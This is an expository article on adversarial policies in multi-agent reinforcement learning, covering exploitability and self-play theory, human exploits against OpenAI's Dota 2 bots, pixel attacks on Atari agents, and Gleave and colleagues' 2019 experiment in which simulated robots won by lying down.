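# Adversarial policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning before the Go attacks of 2022

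## Fixed opponents, best responses and self-play

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular agent by drawing it into mistakes. It may still lose to players whom its target would beat easily. An adversarial policy can affect what its target observes only by taking legal actions in the shared game, whereas the better-known attacks on image classifiers change the pixels that the classifier receives.

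In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated adversarial policies on simulated robots, some of which won by falling over. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues used a learning algorithm called ISMCTS-BR to find weaknesses in strong poker and Go programs. In November 2022, a team that included Gleave announced an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues published the full results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

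A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The victim is the trained agent under attack, and the adversary is the agent that learns to beat it. The victim's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns, which makes the adversary's task much simpler than learning to play the game well.

### From two players to one

The formal setting is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. It has a set of states $S$ (for example, all board positions) and a set of actions for each player. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. A reward function gives each player a reward after every step, and "zero-sum" means that the two rewards always add up to zero. Turn-based games such as Go also fit this definition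 if the player whose turn it isn't has only one action, to wait.

Suppose the adversary is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. What happens next also depends on $b$, which the adversary does not control. But the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, so $b$ comes from a fixed probability distribution $\pi_\nu(b \mid s)$, and averaging over it removes $b$ from the problem:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

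The new transition function $T_\alpha$ depends only on the state and the adversary's own action. The adversary's reward $R_\alpha$ absorbs the victim's action in the same way. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard problem of single-agent reinforcement learning, in which the victim's reactions have the same standing as gravity or friction. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

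$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha^{(t)}\right]$$

where $R_\alpha^{(t)}$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Gleave and colleagues set it to 0.99 and paid the adversary only at the end of an episode, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a tie.

An attacker who knows the rules still does not know $T_\alpha$, because it depends on the victim's hidden policy, so the attacker has to learn by playing. The reduction fails if the victim also learns, since $T_\alpha$ would then change from one game to the next.

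### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A best response to a given opponent is a policy that scores highest against that opponent. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns on average at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A policy's exploitability is how far its average score falls below that value when it plays against a best response to it.

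For a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, researchers often report a related number, NashConv. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, and $\delta_i(\pi)$ for what that player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. Then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi) + \delta_2(\pi)$$

In a zero-sum game, this sum, called NashConv, equals the exploitability of the two policies added together. Papers differ on whether to halve it. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a DeepMind software library for research on games, divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) use "exploitability" for the undivided sum. Published figures for the same agent can therefore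 differ by a factor of two.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so by symmetry the value of the game is 0. The table shows the score for each pure choice against three fixed policies. The last column assumes that both players use the given policy.

| Fixed policy | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability | NashConv |
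|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the 50/30/20 mix of rock, paper and scissors, paper wins half the time and loses a fifth of the time, so its expected score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rock and scissors both have negative expected scores, so paper is the best response and the mix has an exploitability of 0.3. Every policy has an expected score of zero against the uniform mix, which is the game's only equilibrium policy.

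The uniform player earns 0 on average against every opponent, even "always rock", the weakest kind. A player who switches to "always paper" earns 1 per game against "always rock" but now has an exploitability of 1, because scissors beats it every time. An adversarial policy is an extreme case of this trade-off between profiting from one opponent and being exploitable by others.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues found a milder version of this in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. Neural fictitious self-play reached lower exploitability late in training than their own method, but their method won more from a set of fixed opponents. The point applies less strongly to chess and Go than to rock-paper-scissors, because many errors in chess and Go lose outright, and an optimal player would punish them without knowing anything about the opponent. But that player would still have no reason to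 steer the game towards positions that a particular opponent misjudges.

In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute an exact best response, so attackers train an approximate one. For example, an attacker facing the 50/30/20 mix might learn to play paper 80% of the time and rock 20%. It would earn 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22, which proves that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.22, while the true figure is 0.3. An attacker that always played rock would earn −0.1 and would not reveal any weakness, although the victim would be just as exploitable. Any learned attacker therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack does not show that the victim is safe.

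The same arithmetic applies to win rates. In a game without draws, an attacker who wins a fraction $w$ of its games earns $2w - 1$ on average. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0, so a 90% win rate means the opponent's exploitability is at least 0.8. A 40% win rate gives −0.2, which is not a useful bound, though it may still be remarkable for an attacker that plays badly against everyone else.

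### Self-play, transitivity and ratings

The victims in this literature learned mostly by self-play, playing against current or past copies of themselves. This method needs no human opponents, and the opponents improve along with the learner. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used it to train AlphaZero, which started from random play and surpassed the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

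In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but the exploitability never falls below 1. Comparing each version only with the previous one would not reveal this failure. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner, replaced its best network only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it, and every step of this cycle would pass that test.

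The cycle exists because the game lacks transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Where transitivity holds, beating one's predecessor is real progress, since it implies beating everyone the predecessor beat. Chess, Go and sumo look transitive because professionals reliably beat amateurs. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) finds that the property seems to hold among many players of real games. This evidence covers only the players in the data, none of whom had trained against one particular opponent.

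Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, assume that strength is transitive. The system gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a win rate of about 76%. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls this assumption the system's central limitation, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that an Elo rating is essentially a uniform average over the opponents in the pool.

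So a rating depends on who else is in the pool. If eight of ten rock-paper-scissors players always play rock, one always plays paper and one plays the uniform mix, "always paper" tops the table with a score of 94%, counting ties as half a win, even though it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. The uniform player scores 50%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the general weakness that adding near-copies of an agent to the pool can shift everyone's rating. High win rates and ratings are good evidence about typical opponents, but no evidence about an opponent that was not in the pool, such as an adversary trained for one victim.

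### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

AlphaZero and its descendants, including KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero, combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. One part of the network, called the policy network, gives every legal move a probability, known as the prior. The other part, the value network, estimates who will win from the current position, on a scale from −1 to 1.

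Each step of the search, called a simulation or visit, starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running averages of all the moves on the path, switching its sign at each turn because the players have opposite interests. On the way down, the search picks at every position the move $a$ with the highest score

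$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{x} N(s,x)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ its prior, $N$ the number of visits to each move and $c$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term gives moves with few visits a bonus proportional to their prior. After the last simulation, the agent typically plays the most visited move.

Much of the playing strength comes from this selectivity. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80 thousand chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that the priors rule out bad moves without any calculation.

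The drawback is that the search may never try a good move with a very low prior. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) describes a version in which $c$ starts at 2.5 and grows slowly, and an unvisited move counts as a loss, with a value of −1. After 800 simulations, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.1% has a bonus of about 0.07 and a total score of −0.93, so the search will prefer any alternative that is not almost certainly lost. If the best alternative has a score of 0, the move gets its first visit only after more than 60,000 simulations. KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, start unvisited moves from a value near that of the parent position. These moves get their first visit sooner, but a low prior still limits how many more they get.

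Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela Chess Zero a famous chess puzzle with a forced checkmate that begins with a knight check. The policy network gave the check a prior of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%. The program searched 60 million positions, 92.5% of them following the capture and 7.4% the check, and missed the mate. Once the researchers played the check for it, it found the rest within 5.5 million positions. They partly blame the prior. The value estimates also misled the search, because the solution requires a sacrifice that looks bad until the whole mate is visible.

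Training can entrench such a gap. The policy network learns to match the search's visit counts, so a move that gets few visits keeps its low prior. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the priors during self-play to counter this. The gap also affects the opponent's moves, because in ordinary search the agent's own policy network supplies the priors for those too. The search therefore spends few visits on a strange reply that the agent would never play itself.

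More simulations reduce the influence of the priors, so reports of attacks always give the number the victim used. The search doesn't affect the reduction to a single-agent problem, because a frozen network with a fixed search budget is still a fixed policy, though slower to query.

### What the attacker may see and do

With black-box access, the attacker can only play against the victim and observe its actions. Gleave and colleagues worked under this limit, with as many games as they wanted. Gray-box access also lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input, without seeing its weights. Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, which is available whenever the attacker can run a copy of the program, as anyone can if it is open source. It lets an adversary with its own tree search compute the victim's likely reply in positions that have not yet occurred. ISMCTS-BR queries the victim's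 policy in a similar way, although Timbers and colleagues point out that an attacker could train an imitation of the victim instead and accept a weaker best response.

All of these attacks assume that the victim does not adapt. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The assumption still favors the attacker, because a frozen program can keep losing to the same trick, whereas a human player would try something else after a few losses. If the developers do retrain the program, they create a new fixed victim with its own best response, so the old adversary's failure against it would not show how exploitable the new victim is.

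## Why self-play was expected to give robust agents, and the first signs that it did not, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, there were two reasons to expect self-play agents to be hard to exploit. Fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, provably approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and self-play agents had beaten human champions, first at Go and then at the video game Dota 2. But neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, and some of these agents soon lost to players who used odd strategies.

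### Fictitious play and its guarantee

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always responds to its latest copy cycles through the three moves. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by having a player choose, in each round, a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. In self-play, this is the average of the learner's own past copies.

Suppose the learner starts with rock and changes its move whenever another move is equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, and after that it plays each move three times in turn. After 12 rounds it has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. A best response to this mixture is paper, which beats the 4 rocks and loses to the 3 scissors, so it scores an average of 1/12 per game. After $n$ rounds the exploitability of the learner's average play is $1/n$,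 which shrinks towards zero.

In theory, self-play would make agents robust if it led to an equilibrium policy, which is safe against every opponent. No adversary could profit from strange behaviour against such a policy, and developers would not need to anticipate it.

Deep reinforcement learning departs from fictitious play in several ways. The theorem assumes that in every round the learner finds a best response among all possible policies. A neural network improves by small adjustments, so it can settle on a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different policy would do much better. Lanctot and colleagues note that fictitious play can cope with approximate responses, but in a large game nobody can measure how good the approximations are. A best response must also play well in any situation the opponent might bring about, whereas a network learns only from the situations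 that come up in its training games.

The guarantee also covers only the average of all past copies, as the number of rounds grows without limit. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the latest copy still plays a single move every time and has an exploitability of 1. Developers usually deploy the latest copy anyway. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) call their self-play similar in spirit to fictitious play, but say they use the latest policy rather than an average.

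According to Gleave and colleagues, researchers already knew that self-play with deep networks might not converge, or might reach only a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change of policy. The group expected its attack to work even against a victim in a local equilibrium, because an adversary that starts learning from a random policy is not restricted to small changes.

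### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two sides defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march steadily from each base along fixed lanes towards the enemy's. Towers guard the lanes. The full game has five players a side, but some tournaments include one-on-one matches, which a player can win by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

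OpenAI trained a bot by self-play to play one-on-one Dota 2 and tested it in August 2017 around The International, the game's main tournament. On 7 August it beat the former professional Blitz 3–0 and the professionals Pajkatt 2–1 and CC&C 3–0. It then beat Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and, on the main stage, the former world champion Dendi 2–0. OpenAI considered Sumail the top one-on-one player. In its announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI called the bot undefeated against many top professionals and wrote that it had learned to improvise in unfamiliar situations.

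Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller account. Pajkatt had won his game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won and then healed himself. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who bought a wand early, because OpenAI had restricted training to a few dozen item selections. The company added Pajkatt's selection to those used in training.

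OpenAI also set up the bot at an event where visitors played over 1,000 games against it and tried to win by any means. Three kinds of exploit worked. The strangest was creep pulling:

1. The human walks past the front line to the place where the bot's creeps appear, between its second and third towers.
2. As a new group appears, the human provokes it into chasing him, so it leaves the lane.
3. He repeats this with each new group until dozens of creeps are following him around the map.
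4. The human's own creeps now meet little resistance in the lane, and they gradually wear down the bot's tower until it falls.

The second exploit used two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, to make the human's hero faster than the bot's at the start. The human could then get a quick first kill and needed only one more to win. The third was to hit the bot with three to five damage spells in quick succession at the beginning of the game, and several highly ranked players managed it.

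The early spells were skilful play, and the two items gave a real speed advantage. Creep pulling is closer to an adversarial policy, since it wins without fighting the bot and a competent human would presumably intervene. Self-play gave the bot little practice against it, because copies that never pull creeps never have to stop each other from doing it. By contrast, when one version of the bot learned to bait its copies into attacking early, they learned to counter the trick through further self-play.

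OpenAI acknowledged that the bot could "be confused in situations very different from what it's seen". It thought it could fix the exploits in the same way as Pajkatt's, by widening the training, but for the five-player game it wanted a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations". Self-play alone had already proved too narrow during development. OpenAI (2018) recounted that its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against humans. It began to beat humans after the developers randomised the health, speed and other properties of the units during training. When a test player later found a way to beat the one-on-one bot consistently, the developers increased the randomisation and he started to lose.

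### Human exploits against OpenAI Five

For the five-player system, OpenAI Five, the developers took more precautions. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. They wanted to prevent what they called strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor. Each of the $N$ past versions had a score $q_i$, and the program selected version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current agent beat version $i$, the score changed to

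$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

When the current agent lost to a past version, that version's score stayed the same, so past versions that could still win kept a high chance of selection. Dividing by $p_i$ corrected for some versions playing more often than others. The rule concentrated training only on weaknesses that some past version of the agent could exploit.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of strong players and lost a third in which the audience had deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). After eight more months of training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). The company said it had known that its earlier one-on-one bot would be exploitable through clever strategies, but did not know whether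 the new system would be too. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, predicted on his blog that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", gamers' slang for a simple trick that wins.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the humans abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. The 42 defeats matter more for exploitability because they were unevenly distributed. Twenty-nine teams won those games, and one of them won ten in a row.

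ONE Esports, a gaming news site, described how that team did it. The players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes, a strategy known as split-pushing. They intercepted the bots' creeps before they could reach the humans' base. Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots' heroes could not break through alone. The humans also used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and leave unseen. The bots did too little to protect their Ancient, the structure whose loss ends the game, and the humans had bought items that let them destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

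OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, which this strategy denied it, much as creep pulling had let visitors avoid the earlier bot. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had already reported that the bots were weak against invisibility in the 2018 match and that OpenAI was working on the problem. Some of the other weaknesses did not come from self-play. For example, hand-written rules controlled what the bots bought, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pointed out that further training would not change such scripted parts.

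According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman said that nobody had found the easy exploits that human-programmed bots suffer from, and that this made OpenAI more confident that it could make future systems robust. The bots were hard to beat, and the first human win came only after 459 games. But the public had four days to search for weaknesses by hand. GamesBeat put the total at 10.7 years of play, whereas OpenAI Five's training averaged 250 years of play a day. A learning program that searched for weaknesses on that scale could have tried far more strategies.

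To check its methods, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch with OpenAI Five's final settings. After two months, this agent won over 98% of games against the version of OpenAI Five that had beaten the champions, OG. If each agent played each side of the map equally often, that version's exploitability was at least 0.96. But the new agent was probably just a better player, so its wins are not evidence that OpenAI Five could lose to a weak one.

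### Agents that overfit to their partners

Lanctot and colleagues had measured a more general problem in 2017. When two agents learn together, each can adapt so closely to the other's behavior that it plays badly with any other agent. Lanctot's team tested this in laser tag, a simple game in which two agents move around a grid and see only the area near them, mostly in front. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which also sends the other back to a starting position.

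The researchers trained several pairs of agents in exactly the same way, except for the random numbers that started each run. They then let the first agent of every pair play the second agent of every pair, for 100 episodes per match-up, and recorded the two players' combined points. If $\bar{D}$ is the average result for agents that had trained together and $\bar{O}$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

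$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

The paper calls the underlying effect joint-policy correlation. On the smallest map, agents trained in the same run scored 30.44 points together, while agents from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss grew on larger maps, where the agents could see less of the game. Two other grid games, in which the players had less need to react to each other, showed almost no loss.

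| Laser tag map | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

These losses are strikingly large given that the unfamiliar agents had trained under identical conditions and had not been trained to exploit anyone. However, the measure adds both players' points together, so it does not show who would win or how exploitable either agent is. Gleave and colleagues later stressed that their own victims could beat a range of opponents, and so did not have this problem with unfamiliar agents in its simple form.

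The remedy is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a method that trains against a whole collection of policies. It starts with one policy per player and then repeats the following steps:

1. Play all the policies in the collection against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy, which gives each policy in the collection a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn at random with these probabilities, so that it becomes an approximate best response to the mixture.
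4. Add the new policy to the collection.

Several older methods are special cases of this one. Putting all the probability on the newest finished policy gives the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and equal probabilities give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table as the meta-strategy gives an algorithm called double oracle. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium choice when only rock and paper are available, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The equilibrium of the full set plays each move with probability one third, and no further policy can improve on it.

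Lanctot and colleagues saw a risk in double oracle too. Its new policies train only against opponents from an equilibrium, so they may not learn to handle situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. To counter this, they gave every policy in the collection a minimum probability. The table above shows results for a faster approximation of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies in parallel. The loss on the largest map fell to 15.0% with ten levels and 15.6% with five. These figures are for pairs of agents from separate runs of the same method, and no opponent had trained specifically to beat the finished agents.

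### Cycles and exploiters

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explained mathematically when self-play makes progress and when it only cycles. They write $\phi(v, w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, which is positive when $v$ wins. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating $f$, and the result is the difference between the two ratings, $\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$. In a cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses cancel out on average over all possible opponents. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

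Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ on a disc, and the result is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

Each agent on the rim beats those less than half a turn behind it, going clockwise, and loses to those less than half a turn ahead. In self-play, the learner improves against its current copy by moving a little clockwise, so each new agent beats the one before. After a quarter of a turn, the learner beats its original version by the widest possible margin. After half a turn it ties, after three quarters it loses by that same margin, and after a full turn it is back where it started.

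The researchers also compared training methods in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each secretly divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever has more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Here too, no division is best. For example, (6, 0, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4). The final agent from self-play did worse than the collections of agents that three versions of PSRO produced. But the collection of every agent that self-play had produced during training slightly outperformed two of those versions, so much of self-play's disadvantage in Blotto evidently came from discarding the earlier agents. In a second, related game, self-play remained the worst method even with all its agents.

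Balduzzi and colleagues chose both games because they are highly cyclic, and they say that self-play has worked well in chess and Go. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) later argued that cycles become rarer among the strongest players of real games. But Balduzzi's team also warns that testing a limited set of agents cannot rule out cycles, since an agent that always seems to lose may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move.

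DeepMind built the search for such missing opponents into the training of AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. An early version had beaten professionals in private but lost a live match. AlphaStar trained in a league of many agents, which Berner and colleagues describe as learning to beat certain subsets of the others. Some of them, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which DeepMind intended for play against humans. An exploiter that trains against a saved copy of a main agent faces the same single-agent problem as an adversary. In the 2019 league, exploiters could use any strategy that beat their targets, but their purpose was to strengthen the main agents, which could then train against them and learn to resist them.

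### Attacks on the input pixels

A separate line of research had already shown that trained policies could fail badly without any opponent at all. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, adapted a standard attack on image classifiers to agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. For each frame $x$, the attacker computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

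where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for its output, a set of weights on the possible actions. The loss $J$ is low when the network strongly prefers its top action, which the attack assumes to be a good one. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how a change in each pixel would affect this loss. The attack makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss and steers the network away from its preferred action.

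The team attacked agents it had trained on four games with three learning algorithms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. This is about a quarter of the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store, so the altered frames would look identical to the originals. An attacker without access to the victim's network could compute the changes on another network for the same game, which made the attack weaker but still did significant damage in most games.

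Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that such calculated changes to the image harmed an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong at far lower levels than random noise did. Timing also mattered. An attacker who altered the image only when the agent's value estimate was high, meaning it was close to scoring, needed to alter about 120 frames per game. Altering every tenth frame changed about as many frames but did much less harm. Retraining on noisy or altered images made the agent more resistant to the same kind of attack, including at strengths it had not seen. Kos and Song cautioned that slower, more elaborate attacks might still succeed.

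All of these attacks assume that the attacker can change the victim's input directly, which an opponent in a shared world normally cannot do. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving around in front of it, not by adding noise to chosen pixels or making a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter the record of other people's orders. A Go player can only place a stone or pass. Such an opponent still has many legal actions to choose from, and in 2019 Gleave and colleagues tested whether these alone could produce observations that mislead a victim.

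## The 2019 experiment: robots that won by lying down

Gleave and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released their paper in May 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that OpenAI had taught to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. In the running game, the adversary fell to the ground, never touched the runner and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the blocker that the runner had trained with.

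### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues designed the games and trained the players for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They wanted to show that agents can learn complex skills in simple surroundings if their opponents improve along with them. The games take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most players have a two-legged body called the Humanoid, with 17 motorised joints, and the rest have a four-legged body called the Ant, with eight. Each player receives a list of numbers rather than an image, giving the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

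Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a Humanoid runner and a Humanoid blocker start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between two Humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two Humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and a player wins by remaining on its feet after the other has fallen.
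- Sumo Ants is the same contest between two Ants.

The 2019 experiment left out Run to Goal, in which both players race to opposite ends, because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in how a player wins.

The players could not even stand when training began, so they would almost never have won by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore started them on an easier reward. At step $t$ of a game that ends at step $T$, a player received

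$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ rewards basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and $R$ is the reward for the result of the game. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to zero over roughly the first tenth of training, and from then on only the result counted. Each player met randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. When the researchers had used only the newest version, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

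The trained players were fairly skilful. Blockers learned to raise an arm and runners learned to duck under it, while kickers darted left and right to deceive the goalie. Bansal and colleagues also tested a Humanoid wrestler alone in simulated wind, which it had never experienced in training. At the weakest force they tested, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 timesteps, while a robot trained only to walk lasted 179.

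The victims were trained networks that OpenAI had published: one runner, three kickers, three Humanoid wrestlers and four Ant wrestlers, each trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. The runner's network reacts only to the current observation, while the others contain an LSTM, a component that carries some memory from one timestep to the next.

### Training the adversaries

The adversary took the place of the victim's opponent. With only black-box access to the fixed victim, Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the same algorithm that had produced the victims. PPO lets the current policy play for a while and estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for every action it took, meaning how much better the game went than the policy would have expected from that situation. It then adjusts the network to increase

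$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(l_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

where $l_t$ is the probability of the action under the adjusted policy, divided by its probability under the old one. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. The clipping removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one round, here 20%, because the estimates are noisy and a large step could ruin the policy. Each round used 16,384 timesteps of play, which makes about 1,200 rounds over the whole of training.

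The adversary began with a random policy and, unlike the victims, received no reward for standing or walking, only for the result of the match. Gleave told Daniel Filan in a 2020 podcast interview that he had not expected this to work, because a beginner would hardly ever beat a capable victim, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

Training an adversary took 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, and about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures exclude the search for good settings, in which the team tried 100 random combinations on two of the games. For each victim, they trained five adversaries from different random seeds and tested the best one over 1,000 matches. This is reasonable in a search for weaknesses, because one successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, but the resulting win rates don't represent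 a typical training run.

### Win rates and behaviour

The team compared each adversary with the other OpenAI players, which they called normal opponents. They also tested an opponent that moved its joints at random and one that applied no force to its joints and collapsed. The table gives the share of games that each type of opponent won. For games with several victims, it shows the victim against which the adversary had its median lead over the best normal opponent. The normal opponents' win rates in Kick and Defend and in Sumo Humans come from slides for a talk by Gleave and colleagues.

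| Game | Adversary | Best normal opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 62% | 71% | under 1% |

The clearest success was in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, with nothing in its way, lost its balance and fell. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the blocker's average score rose from −0.06 to 0.72. That gain of 0.78 is a lower bound on NashConv for this runner and its training partner, so the two were far from a Nash equilibrium even after hundreds of millions of timesteps of self-play.

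In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie also stayed on the ground and made no attempt to block the ball. The kicker often failed to kick it properly and sometimes fell over. The adversarial goalie's improvement over normal goalies was smaller than the adversary's improvement in You Shall Not Pass, partly because the median kicker already lost four games in five to the best normal goalie. Gleave and colleagues reported results only for adversarial goalies. Gleave told Filan that goalies had worked better in early experiments and that the team had not gone back to kickers after improving its method. He expected kickers to be harder to train because they would have to confuse the goalie and then get up and score, while a goalie wins if the kicker malfunctions.

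In Sumo Humans, where lying down loses the game at once, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena and wait. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The other two lost 62% and 45% of their games, less often than they lost to normal opponents. Even 45% is surprisingly high against a wrestler that kneels and hardly attacks, but only the first victim's results give much support to the claim that adversaries do better than normal opponents in this game. In Sumo Ants, the attack did poorly.

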